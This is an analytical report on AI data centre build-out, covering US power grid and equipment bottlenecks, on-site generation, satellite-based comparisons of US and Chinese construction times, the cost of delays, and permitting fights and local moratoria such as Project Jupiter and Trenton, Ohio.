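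*Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the backlog contains 2,600 gigawatts of power plants and storage, more than twice the country's installed capacity. If developers withdraw at the usual rate, only about 730 gigawatts will remain. Data centres have a separate queue, which also includes projects that won't be built. In Texas, data centre requests totalled 143.5 gigawatts in October 2025, when the highest demand the state's grid had ever met was 85.9 gigawatts.

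Reforming the queue wouldn't be enough, because projects that get through it can still fail. On PJM, the largest American grid, which stretches from Chicago to New Jersey, about 57 gigawatts of projects have passed their studies and have signed or been offered a connection agreement. But Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that since 2020 developers have abandoned about 24 gigawatts with signed agreements, mainly because they couldn't get permits, equipment or finance. PJM's auction for 2027–28 left it about 6.5 gigawatts short of its target reserve. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect spare firm capacity across the country to run out by 2027.

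Much of the delay comes from equipment. Large transformers, which change the voltage so that electricity can travel over long lines or enter a building, are made to order. The waits for gas turbines and for the transformers that connect power plants have grown from about 18 months to three or four years. A gas plant that once took two years to develop now takes at least four. *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) gives waits of five years or more for large turbines and high-voltage transformers. The estimates cover somewhat different equipment, but under all of them, a company that ordered a large gas plant today could not run it before 2030.

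Wen Yonggang of Nanyang Technological University pointed out to Yew and Wen that the United States doesn't make enough transformers for its own needs and imports some from China. American construction therefore depends slightly on Chinese industry, and Beijing has another product it could withhold.

Manufacturers could build more factories, and some are doing so. Horton, a former official in the British energy department, says they hesitate because an earlier boom ended in cuts. American power companies added more than 200 gigawatts of plants between 2000 and 2005, but there was little new demand by the end. ABB, one of the largest transformer makers, closed factories and cut a tenth of the staff in that business. A manufacturer that expects AI spending to fall has good reason to keep its customers waiting rather than expand. AI companies could change that by paying for factories in advance.

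Transmission lines take the longest to build. The International Energy Agency (IEA), as cited by Yew and Wen, estimates four to eight years in advanced economies.

### Generating on site and using less at the peak

Developers who can't wait for the grid make their own electricity. When xAI's first data centre in Memphis opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. For Colossus 2, it placed the turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted 59 turbines at the Mississippi site in satellite images from May 2026. When opponents asked a court to shut them down, xAI said its data centres "cannot currently function" without them.

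This kind of power is usually more expensive than grid power, but AI companies can afford it because energy is a small part of a data centre's cost. Reliability used to be a bigger obstacle. Data centre operators traditionally aimed for about five minutes of outage a year, and an isolated power plant needs a lot of spare machinery to achieve that. AI labs now accept much lower reliability. Many of Meta's newer sites are designed for 99 percent availability, or about three and a half days of outage a year, and have no backup generators.

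Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site power to supply well over half of new American data centres from 2028. The large turbine makers are sold out for years, but buyers have turned to fuel cells, piston engines and small turbines from other companies, and this has proved "far easier than many had feared". xAI has even installed eight generators made from old aircraft engines, according to *美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈* by Xinhua (2026), the Chinese state news agency.

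Horton doubts that this can continue at the scale AI needs. Solar panels and batteries are quick to make and could power a 100-megawatt site. But a private network of several gigawatts needs the same high-voltage transformers as the public grid, with the same wait, and portable turbines take longer to get as more companies want them. The objection is serious for the largest campuses, but it doesn't yet fit Colossus 2, which reached nearly a gigawatt of IT power with turbines and batteries. Perhaps a company can reach that scale by joining many small units, or perhaps xAI got to the suppliers first.

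The existing grid could carry more data centres if they agreed to cut back when demand peaks. Operators build the grid for those few hours a year, and much of it is idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, reports that cutting data centres' annual consumption by 0.25 percent, the equivalent of switching them off completely for 22 hours a year, would free 76 gigawatts of capacity. CFR has also questioned the consensus that AI requires an expensive expansion of the power system.

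The 76 gigawatts is a theoretical maximum, and so far the rules give data centres little reason to offer it. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* explains that planners assume every data centre will draw its full power when the grid is most strained, and that no framework rewards large users for cutting back. Texas already has a similar arrangement for power plants, which can connect before grid upgrades are complete if they switch off when the lines are full. Projects get through its queue faster than anywhere else in the country. In his letter, Lehane asks for the same treatment for data centres, and OpenAI says its own are designed to use less power when demand peaks. Ostrovsky cautions that if this were easy, data centres would already be doing it.

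A company can also spread one training run over several sites, so that no single site needs all the power. In the simplest method, each site processes part of a batch of data, and the sites then combine their results before updating the model. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* analyzes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites. Spreading out a run helps with a local power shortage, but the run still needs the same total power.

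### Epoch's case, and a year of evidence

In "Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?", published in December 2025, Ho, Edelman, You and Denain of Epoch AI argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. In the guide Epoch published seven months later, Ostrovsky wrote that American supply will "probably" keep up and gave three reasons.

American electricity generation has hardly grown in decades, but neither has demand. The price stayed roughly flat after inflation, whereas it should have risen if the country had wanted more power and failed to build it. Ostrovsky's second point is that electricity costs little compared with chips, so a company that can pay for the chips can outbid almost anyone for the power. The third is that there are several ways to meet the need: gas turbines, solar power with batteries, and flexible demand. On current trends, American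 AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by 2030. That is a lot, but less than the average of 120 gigawatts that all of American industry used in 2025.

The point about flat demand is correct, and it rebuts the idea that Americans have forgotten how to build power plants, but it is weaker evidence of how quickly they can start again. Wholesale electricity in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states cost 76 percent more in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. A rich buyer can get a transformer that would have gone to someone else, but the country still has the same number of transformers. High prices lead companies to build new factories, but that takes years. The IEA found that waits for critical grid components have doubled in three years, which suggests that supply has not yet caught up.

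Forecasts of a shortfall have multiplied since Epoch's essay. Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to need 97 gigawatts by 2028 and to be 70 gigawatts short, Xinhua reports. The bank thinks that bypassing the grid with on-site gas, fuel cells and nuclear power could cut the shortfall by about half, to 33 gigawatts.

These shortfalls depend heavily on how much demand the forecaster assumes. Horton expects American AI data centres to grow from 5 gigawatts in 2025 to 50 in 2030. The 2025 figure is too low, since Epoch put the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the end of that year and most of that compute is American. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect yearly additions to rise from 21 gigawatts to 84 by 2030, a total of more than 230 gigawatts over five years. With some help from on-site power, the grid could supply Epoch's 100 gigawatts but still fall far short of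 230.

Delayed projects are better evidence than forecasts, but a shortage of power doesn't explain every delay. Horton cites an April Bloomberg report that only a third of the 12 gigawatts of data centre campuses planned for 2026 were under construction. According to Mills, Goldman Sachs counts 86 projects that developers have cancelled or significantly delayed since January. It presents them as part of an energy bottleneck but links 76 of them directly to local opposition. A lack of electricity can also have a legal cause. After regulators held up the gas pipeline for a large New Mexico site's own power plant, Oracle warned the site's developer in September that it might pay late.

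The data centres switched on so far support Epoch's view. The largest AI data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, had about 1,037 megawatts of IT power in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), and the record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The American share of new compute also rose in the first half of 2026. If power had already stopped the build-out, neither increase would have happened. But these sites used the last of the grid's spare capacity, along with the first on-site generators, and the next sites will have to manage without that spare capacity. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was already saying in late 2025 that the company's main shortage was power rather than chips.

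On balance, Epoch looks right about 2026 and perhaps 2027. Whether it is right about 2028 to 2030 depends on on-site power growing from an emergency measure into the main supply, which nobody has yet shown is possible.

A power shortage would leave the United States with much less compute but would not give China the lead. If on-site generation supplied nothing and data centres got half of the 15 gigawatts of firm capacity that the grid adds each year, they would have 5 to 6 gigawatts of IT power after overheads. At Colossus 2's efficiency, that could run 6 to 7 million H100e, compared with the 880,000 that Huawei makes. The more immediate danger is that Nvidia would sell the chips Americans couldn't power to buyers who could, including data centres in the Gulf and South-East Asia. How many of those chips Chinese companies could then rent would depend on how well Washington enforced its November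 rule.

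## How fast AI data centres are built in each country

Chips and electricity can't provide compute until a building is ready for them, and many people assume that China gets its buildings ready much sooner. In the best-known version of this claim, Huang compared an American data centre, which he said takes three years from breaking ground to a working AI supercomputer, with a Chinese hospital built "in a weekend". He gave no figure for a Chinese data centre. He was rating the two countries on five layers of AI, from energy at the bottom to applications at the top, and he thought China had the edge in infrastructure "because they are builders", according to the CSIS transcript.

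Hospital construction is a poor guide to how fast a country can build AI data centres. Even the emergency hospital that Wuhan put up early in the Covid-19 pandemic took about ten days, and builders assembled it largely from prefabricated rooms. An AI data centre needs transformers, industrial cooling and tens of thousands of chips, and a large workforce can't install them until suppliers deliver them. A fair test of Huang's claim has to compare data centre construction times in the two countries, measured between the same start and end points.

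### Dating a building site from space

Companies disclose little about their construction schedules, so researchers rely heavily on commercial satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists the features an analyst can identify when each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less: very large data halls, usually with flat, pale roofs; regular rows of backup generators beside them; substations with visible transformers; and cooling towers with big circular fans. The study examined one site in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, and found that company announcements did not always match what was on the ground.

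Epoch AI uses such images to date each project. It counts from when land clearing or construction becomes visible, or when a local permit records it. For American sites, it normally assumes that a data centre starts running 150 days after its roof is finished, to allow time to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. If the cooling or power equipment still isn't there after 150 days, Epoch doesn't count the data centre as running until that equipment appears.

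The assumed time from a complete structure to a running building is shorter for China. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, which covers a campus in Inner Mongolia run by the Chinese data centre company VNET, puts it at three months. If an American and a Chinese structure were completed on the same day, the Chinese building would therefore appear to start running about two months earlier. Chinese crews may be that much faster, but a lead of a month or two in these data could come from the assumption alone.

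Epoch AI estimates a data centre's size from its cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so Epoch AI identifies the cooling units, estimates how much heat they can remove, and calculates the IT power from that. The true cooling capacity can be twice or half the estimate, depending on how fast the fans run. In the two cases where Epoch AI knew the real capacity, its estimates were almost exact, and where it had some other reference point, they were within a factor of 1.5.

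Researchers can also check American projects against permits for air quality, water use and building work. In China they have company disclosures and the occasional official notice, such as the one that recorded the completion of a building at Huawei's Horinger campus in September 2026.

It is harder to tell whether a finished building is running. At Horinger, Cottier and Bye saw what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured "ghosts" around the fans. Turning blades leave these ghosts because satellites record different colours at slightly different moments. But high-resolution images are infrequent. One from 5 March 2026 shows a crane over Horinger's Building 4, and one from 12 May shows the building in use, with cars parked outside. The building could have started running at any time in those ten weeks.

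Satellite images don't show the chips, so to work out which ones Horinger holds, Cottier and Bye assumed that four months pass between a chip's sale and its first use. They estimated that it has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, for a total of 81,000 H100e. The uncertainty in that total spans an almost fourfold range, but the construction dates are probably right to within a few months.

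### Four sites compared

Stargate Abilene is OpenAI's campus in Texas. Its dates come mainly from *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The other dates come from Epoch. Months are counted from the first land clearing.

| Site | Time to first operation | Power at that point | Later growth |
|---|---|---|---|
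| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 8 months | 239 MW | 946 MW after 16 months |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 13 to 16 months | 147 MW | 824 MW by late 2026 |
| VNET, Ulanqab | 15 months | 38 MW | 221 MW after 20 months |
| Huawei Horinger | 20 months | 42 MW | 170 MW after 34 months |

Colossus 2 is by far the fastest build. When Musk's xAI began clearing land there in February 2025, Horinger's first building was already structurally complete. By mid-June 2026, Colossus 2 had about 1.1 million H100e, according to Epoch AI, while Horinger had 41,000. Epoch AI's newer count for Colossus 2 is 1,246 megawatts and almost 1.5 million H100e, which moves it ahead of Amazon's Indiana site in power as well as compute.

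But xAI had a head start because it put its first chips in a building already on the site. It also generated its own power instead of waiting for the grid, and few developers can both reuse a building and supply their own power.

Abilene is a better guide to how fast a well-funded American company can build. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that OpenAI got power to the first phase in thirteen months, though elsewhere they cite an Epoch estimate of about sixteen months from the start of construction. The project received its first permit for on-site gas turbines within two weeks of applying. Nvidia's chips began arriving in June 2025, and about 100,000 were running by December. Amazon's Indiana site grew faster, reaching nearly 500 megawatts within eighteen months.

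The Horinger campus has taken longer. Workers began clearing all three of its zones in October 2023, and the first building was running in June 2025. The second followed eleven months later and the third by August 2026, when the site reached 81,000 H100e. Epoch AI finds that the Horinger buildings took about two years on average from the start of work on the shell to nearly full operation. It expects a fifth AI building, the only new one under construction in August, to open in early 2028. A similar building at Huawei's campus in Wuhu, in eastern China, took an estimated eighteen months.

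Epoch AI estimates that the buildings in the eastern cluster of VNET's campus took roughly a year each from land clearing to operation, and four of them now supply about 123,000 H100e, perhaps to ByteDance. The western cluster is on course to take about two years per building. Workers cleared that land in late 2024, but none of its four buildings was structurally complete by mid-2026.

The best evidence for Chinese speed comes from Galaxy, another campus in Ulanqab, which a team from SemiAnalysis toured in September 2026. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) reports that Galaxy's first 120 megawatts took less than a year to build and cost a fifth as much as in the United States. It also cites a local report of nearly 30,000 construction workers on 22 data centre projects in the surrounding industrial zone. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure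 Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) gives a similar pace for China, 100 megawatts in 12 months.

Galaxy's one-year build time may not be comparable with the times in the table, because it ends when the developer delivered the phase. The tenants, two large Chinese internet companies, may still have had to install their chips. If that took three months, Galaxy would have taken up to fifteen months, about the same as Abilene.

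The low cost also matters less than it seems. IT equipment makes up about 80 percent of the capital cost of an AI data centre, according to Bank of America research that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite. If a Chinese developer paid the American price for the equipment and a fifth of the American price for everything else, the project would be only 16 percent cheaper.

### The typical American project

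Researchers mostly study very large sites, and in the United States a site usually has to grow quickly to become one of the largest. Colossus 2 is therefore a bad guide to how fast the average site is built. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites take under two years to go from empty land to operation.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how long American data centres typically take to begin operating, using 20 projects in Epoch's database, some of them still unfinished. On average, projects that relied on their own power took 13 months, and those that relied on the grid took 25. The team raised these figures to 18 and 30 months because waits for the grid have grown since the earliest projects and Epoch may have picked unusually fast ones. Another reason was that xAI's first Memphis site had run turbines before it had formal air permits, which other developers can't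 count on doing. The paper's American estimate is the midpoint of the adjusted figures, 24 months. Without the adjustments, it would be 19 months.

Huang's figure of three years is therefore too long for getting the first chips running, but it may be right for completing a whole site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that a 100-megawatt data centre needs another year after first operation to reach full capacity, for a total of 36 months. Colossus 2 and the Indiana site far exceeded 100 megawatts well before their third year.

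At the four Chinese sites, the comparable times range from about 12 months at Galaxy to 20 at Horinger. China seems to build faster than American developers who wait for a grid connection, and at about the same pace as those who generate their own power. The first phases at VNET and Horinger were much smaller than Abilene's. If China does get sites running sooner, its advantage is probably closer to one year than to three.

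Four sites are a weak basis for judging a country. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a project that maps Epoch's data, counts only three Chinese sites among 86 and attributes this to the limits of open sources. Epoch's coverage has since grown to 99 sites, still mostly American. The Chinese sites were also selected for their size. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese data centre hubs for large AI sites and found only two, VNET's and Huawei's at Wuhu, that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. A faster Chinese site could have been missed, especially if it is small or its owner publishes nothing.

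### Slow building or missing chips

Builders who take two years to finish a site might have been able to finish it sooner. A developer who expects no chips until next spring has little reason to pay for night shifts this winter. The same is true if the tenant, the loan or the grid connection is late.

In February 2025, Horinger's Building 4 was structurally complete except for several cooling towers, and by June most of the paving and landscaping around it was done, but it was not running until the spring of 2026. Fitting a few cooling towers shouldn't take a year, so the building seems to have been waiting for something, possibly for chips, since Huawei had few to spare in that period. However, a late delivery of cooling equipment would look the same from above, so the cause can't be determined from the images.

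Some of Horinger's racks are probably empty as well. The cooling equipment on the four AI buildings could support 286 megawatts of IT power, but Epoch expects only 216 when all four are running, because it applies the occupancy rate of about 76 percent reported for data centres across the surrounding district. Huawei's own buildings could be fuller or emptier.

Weak demand is an unlikely explanation for China as a whole. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad because Chinese customers want more than it can make. Individual data centres can still lack tenants, and reports of high vacancy in China are common. Everlyn and colleagues call "China is empty" a lazy assumption, and count more than 24 gigawatts of Chinese data centres of all kinds, compared with 56 in the United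 States. Many older data halls were not designed for AI, so an empty one doesn't mean that China has AI-ready space to spare.

Waiting for electricity can delay Chinese data centres too, despite the national surplus. *China Mobile AI Cards* (Sean, 2026), a newsletter article, reports that the state-owned telephone company China Mobile had only 13.6 percent of its 2026 AI projects running by November, and attributes the delay to the wait for substations. Servers can arrive in 30 days, and the company doesn't seem to be short of money, since it plans to spend more than 100 billion yuan on computing in 2027. One newsletter's account of one company is thin evidence, but it is a reason to doubt that Chinese developers always have power when they want it.

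VNET's two clusters are more informative than a comparison between countries, because the same company built both on the same campus. Its contractors had just finished buildings in about a year, so something other than inexperience must have slowed the other cluster. The cause may have been a shortage of chips, a tenant in less of a hurry, or a shortage of workers, since so many other projects were under way in Ulanqab.

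For the American lead, what matters is whether China has enough buildings for its chips, and a country can make up for slow projects by running more of them at once:

capacity added per year = projects under way × size of each ÷ years each takes

If all 22 projects around Galaxy were 120-megawatt AI data centres and each took a year to build, that one zone would add 2.6 gigawatts a year, within the 1.8 to 3.2 gigawatts that all of Huawei's 2026 chips need. If each project took two years, China would need two or three such zones. The real projects surely vary in size and purpose, but on these assumptions China needs little construction for the chips it makes. Under the smallest-input rule, B is well above C, so faster building would add almost no compute.

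That would change if China had many more chips, which is the situation the construction argument is about. Galaxy would then be a better guide than Horinger, because it shows what Chinese builders do for customers in a hurry. DeepSeek's planned site of roughly one gigawatt in Ulanqab, where the government wants computing to go, will be an early test. It could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. If the halls are ready on time but half empty, the problem will clearly be a lack of chips.

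### What a year's delay costs

American companies have the chips, so they lose more when a building is late. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate this loss with a financial model of an imaginary 100-megawatt data centre filled with Nvidia's GB200 chips. The model combines twelve years of revenue and costs with the value of the business at the end, for the same site in ten countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, Germany, France, Finland, India, South Korea, Australia and the United Arab Emirates. It doesn't include China, so it can't show whether a Chinese site would do better.

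In the United States such a data centre is worth about $10 billion over its life. The model gives the following losses from that value:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $550 million |
| Doubled electricity price | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| 20 percent tariff on servers, partly passed on to buyers | $172 million |

A company should therefore be willing to pay double for electricity if that gets its data centre running a year sooner, which helps explain why developers accept expensive on-site power.

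Most of the $550 million comes from the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which investors mark down money that arrives later. The model uses 6 percent after inflation. If a business worth $10 billion starts a year late and is otherwise unchanged, the loss is:

$10 billion − ($10 billion ÷ 1.06) ≈ $570 million

The model thus treats a one-year delay as moving the whole business a year later, with no customers lost and the chips bought later too. That is reasonable if the developer hears about the delay early, but it understates the loss if the chips are already in a warehouse. The model assumes chips are replaced every four years, so a year in storage could waste a quarter of their useful life. At Colossus 2's cost per megawatt, the IT equipment for 100 megawatts costs about $3 billion, and a quarter of that is $750 million.

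The estimate also depends on guesses about revenue. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that a GB200 initially rents for $10 an hour and is busy 70 percent of the time. If steady revenue were 5 percent higher, the site's value would rise by about 8.5 percent, more than the 5.5 percent lost to a year's delay. Strong demand can therefore make up for slow construction, at least for the owner.

It can't make up for a year's delay in a race between countries. A company that trains its next model a year late may find a competitor has released a better one, and the model's rental prices don't capture that loss. Huang put the American lead in models at about six months, which is half the length of that delay.

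Delay also reduces how much compute the whole country adds. SemiAnalysis expects American data centres to grow by 21 gigawatts in 2026. At two years per project, sustaining that pace requires about 42 gigawatts of projects under way at any time. If every project took three years and developers started no extra ones, the United States would add only 14 gigawatts a year. That is a third less, though still several times what China's own chips need.

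Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank the United States second of ten countries for how fast it builds AI data centres. A typical project takes about 24 months there, compared with about 22 in the United Arab Emirates, the fastest, and 42 in Germany, the slowest. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, behind Finland, Canada and India as well. The 24-month estimate leaves out the planning and land permits that come before a company announces a project or breaks ground, so the full American wait is longer.

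## Permits, courts and local opposition in the United States

An American developer needs several permissions before its data centre can run, and some can come after the buildings are finished. Gentin (2026) reported in *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* that Project Jupiter, a campus in southern New Mexico for Oracle and OpenAI, had some finished buildings but no power in early November. The state and the developers had just asked to postpone a hearing on its air permit.

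Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026) gives the campus's stated value as up to $165 billion. If the campus matched Colossus 2's efficiency, 2.45 gigawatts could run the equivalent of about 2 million H100 chips after cooling and other losses. That is slightly more than ChinaTalk's estimate of all the AI compute inside China at the start of the year, and more than twice the compute Huawei makes in 2026.

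### The permissions one site needs

Most of the usual times in this table come from Anthropic's 2025 account of the American process.

| Permission | Who decides | Usual time | Project Jupiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning and land use | City or county | Months, often years | Buildings already standing |
| Federal environmental review | The federal agency involved | One to two years, sometimes more | Disputed review of the gas pipeline |
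| Right of way for a pipeline | Each landowner | Varies | State refused in March and July 2026 |
| Air permit | Usually the state | Up to a year for large polluters | No hearing by early November |
| New transmission line | State utility commission | Over ten years on average to complete a line | Avoided |
| Grid connection for a power plant | Utility or grid operator | Four to six years | Avoided |

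Jupiter's developers planned their own power plant to avoid needing transmission permits and a grid connection. In 2024 the Institute for Progress (IFP) had called on-site generation the most viable near-term option, because both were taking ten years. But Jupiter has had trouble getting the air permit and gas supply that a private gas plant needs.

The federal Clean Air Act limits pollution, but states issue most of the permits. Project Jupiter's developers replaced their planned gas turbines with fuel cells, which make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction. The site would still emit 10.1 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, twice as much as Albuquerque, according to *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park* (D'Ammassa, 2026).

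In July 2026 New Mexico scheduled a public air quality hearing on Project Jupiter for 19 October. Two weeks later the state moved it up to 14 September, and environmental lawyers worried about the rush, according to *Project Jupiter air quality hearing moved to September* (Bowling, 2026). The state's Supreme Court then suspended the process. On 1 September the judges unanimously refused to lift the suspension temporarily, according to *NM Supreme Court denies request from Project Jupiter developers* (Salas, 2026). In mid-September they rejected two challenges to the project and let the process resume, but the hearing date had already passed.

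In October it emerged that new modelling had doubled some estimates of pollutant concentrations (Searchlight New Mexico, *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions*, 2026). Oracle then said it would try to cut the site's emissions by more than 30 percent (Heatmap, *A Giant Data Center Offers a Permitting Reform Test Case*, 2026).

The gas would come through a pipeline less than 18 miles long. Energy Transfer, a Texas company, first described it as a $60 million project to carry gas from El Paso. Because the line crosses a state border, it needs approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). That approval is subject to the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a decision before making it. Since 2023 the law has given agencies one year to finish a short *environmental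 assessment* and two years to finish a full *environmental impact statement*, though they can extend both deadlines.

FERC chose the short assessment and left the data centre's emissions out of it. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, objected in October that this was like studying a car's fuel line and choosing to "completely ignore the emissions coming out of the tailpipe" (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review*). Precedent favours FERC. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the US Supreme Court ruled that an agency reviewing a railway need not study the oil drilling and refining that the railway would serve. Torrez's best reply is that the pipeline's only purpose is to supply the data centre, so the two are one project.

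New Mexico's land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, has twice refused to let the Project Jupiter pipeline cross state land. She cited environmental concerns and the small revenue, according to *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again* (D'Ammassa, 2026). Her refusal may not be final, because the Supreme Court held in *PennEast Pipeline v. New Jersey* (2021) that a company with a federal pipeline certificate can take the state land it needs if it pays for it.

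The expected completion date has slipped from 15 August 2026 to 1 February 2027. In September Oracle sent the developer a *force majeure* notice, which invokes a contract clause about events outside the parties' control. Xinhua reports that Oracle will delay its payments if the project isn't running on schedule in 2028. *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter* (Gentin, 2026) reports that Oracle is also considering bringing in gas by truck. Trucked gas costs about four times as much, and Oracle already uses it at a site near Salt Lake City. Trucks would avoid the pipeline dispute, but the plant would still need the air permit because its emissions would be the same.

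The state can still stop Jupiter's power plant by refusing the air permit. FERC can refuse to approve the pipeline, and a court can send either decision back to the agency that made it.

### Slow decisions and strict rules

Weak regulatory capacity has delayed Project Jupiter at least as much as strict rules have. At the end of October, neither the Environment Department nor the hearing officer would officially decide what to do about the air quality permit's unrealistic timetable, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026). A looser pollution limit wouldn't have settled who sets the timetable. More staff might have prevented the problem by modeling the emissions earlier.

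A quick decision also saves time only if it survives a challenge. Suppose a review takes *r* months, and there is a probability *p* that a court will send it back for another *d* months of work. The expected wait is:

r + p × d

In a hypothetical example, one agency reviews a project in six months but has a 50 percent chance of needing another year, so its reviews take 12 months on average. A more careful agency applies the same standards but takes nine months, with a 10 percent chance of needing another year. Its reviews are faster on average, at about 10 months.

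The amount of regulation matters too, because each extra approval adds another review and another chance of a lawsuit. A government can save time by dropping approvals that protect nobody. It can also save time without reducing regulation, by making decisions more competently.

### One federal law in Texas and California

The Clean Air Act applies equally in Texas and California, but the two states have added different procedures to it. Texas offers standard permits for many gas generators, with conditions written in advance. OpenAI's Abilene site got its first turbine permit within two weeks of applying. In California, regional air districts issue the permits. The state also has a general environmental review law, which Texas does not. That law, the California Environmental Quality Act, requires cities and counties to study a project's effects before they approve it, and opponents can sue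 if they think the study is inadequate.

A Texas data centre can also often get its gas without the federal review that Jupiter's short line requires, because a pipeline that stays inside the state usually needs no certificate from FERC.

The states also give local governments different powers. Texas counties have only the powers that the state legislature grants them, which don't include general zoning. Hill County passed what appears to be the first moratorium, or temporary ban, on new data centres by a Texas county. After a lawsuit, it replaced the ban with a checklist for developers in June 2026 (Goldenstein, 2026, *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit*). Developers have also threatened legal action against other counties in north Texas that tried to regulate data centres (Arauz Peña, 2026, *Rural North Texas counties trying to regulate data centers face legal threats*).

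California counties can zone land and can impose an emergency moratorium if they show an immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare. Imperial County tried this, but in September a judge found that it had too little evidence (Dodd, 2026, *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*). It could try again with better evidence. Hill County, which also lost its ban, would probably need its state legislature to give it more power.

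Texas is a poor test of what better regulatory capacity alone could achieve, because its speed comes partly from demanding less of developers. Its approach could also change. DIGITIMES's *China's AI data center catch-up hinges on three US policy scenarios* (2026) treats the November election of a Democratic governor, Gina Hinojosa, as a new source of uncertainty for data centre projects there.

### Moratoria, lawsuits and the November votes

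*Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August 2026 most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data centre construction. Governors and legislators in other states were hesitant to follow New York's example at the state level. That month, commentator James Pethokoukis's newsletter *Faster, Please!* listed a Heatmap report that 75 percent of Americans opposed data centre development in their area.

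On 3 November, voters favoured restricting data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Giella (2026), in *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*, reports that they approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped them. These places aren't typical, because a measure reaches the ballot only where data centres are already controversial, but the results broadly fit the national poll.

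The vote in Trenton, Ohio, set up a legal test of whether a new ban can stop a data centre already under construction. About 80 percent of voters supported a city charter amendment that bans data centres above 25 megawatts. The property company Prologis was building one of 250 megawatts at the time. The city had begun approving its plans in September 2025 and issued a zoning certificate that December. A resident appealed in April 2026 and lost in June. On 12 November Prologis sued the city in federal court, arguing that it had a *vested right* to finish because it held valid permits and had spent more than $42 million relying on them. Residents' lawyers want the city to revoke the certificate.

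Vested rights protect a project from later changes in the law. In Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, developers applied before the city tightened its zoning rules in October, so the planning commission judged their application under the old rules. It approved the application 5–0 despite residents' opposition.

Developers elsewhere have challenged the bans themselves. They claim, among other things, that officials exceeded their authority and violated due process and equal protection, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*. In Logan County, Illinois, the state's attorney declared a 12-month moratorium invalid, which allowed a $5 billion project to proceed to review (Olsen, 2026, *Data center moratorium declared invalid*). Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit* reports that a federal judge dismissed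 a developer's case in Tennessee, partly because of inconsistencies about what property interest it was claiming, though the developer can sue again.

| Place | Restriction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hill County, Texas | Moratorium | County withdrew it after a lawsuit |
| Logan County, Illinois | 12-month moratorium | State's attorney declared it invalid |
| Imperial County, California | Emergency moratorium | Judge found too little evidence for it |
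| Tennessee | Moratorium | Developer's lawsuit failed, but it can sue again |
| Trenton, Ohio | 25-megawatt limit | Lawsuit filed in November |
| Bethlehem, Pennsylvania | Stricter zoning | Earlier application went ahead under the old rules |

Moratoria that counties pass in a hurry seem legally weak. Permanent zoning rules and charter amendments may last longer, at least against projects that don't yet have permits. If so, the November votes will affect the data centres of 2028 and later more than those already under construction.

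### How much capacity opposition has stopped

None of the named projects had clearly failed by late November. Jupiter was waiting for power, Trenton's data centre was in court, and the Bethlehem and Logan County projects were moving through the approval process. Jupiter and Trenton together total 2.7 gigawatts.

The best national figure is Goldman Sachs's count, which links 76 cancelled or delayed projects to local opposition. The count doesn't include capacity, so that has to be estimated. According to Xinhua, a website that tracks American data centres lists about 400 under construction, with 69.6 gigawatts of demand, and nearly 1,200 planned, with 276.3 gigawatts. Those under construction average about 170 megawatts each, and those planned about 230. If the 76 projects are of similar size, they represent roughly 13 to 17 gigawatts, or 4 to 5 percent of the total under construction or planned.

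That estimate could easily be too low, because large sites attract more opposition. It could also overstate the damage, since some of the projects are only delayed and others might never have found power or funding. Still, at the rate used for Jupiter, 13 to 17 gigawatts could run about 11 to 14 million H100e, close to what Huawei might make in 2030 under Epoch's optimistic scenario.

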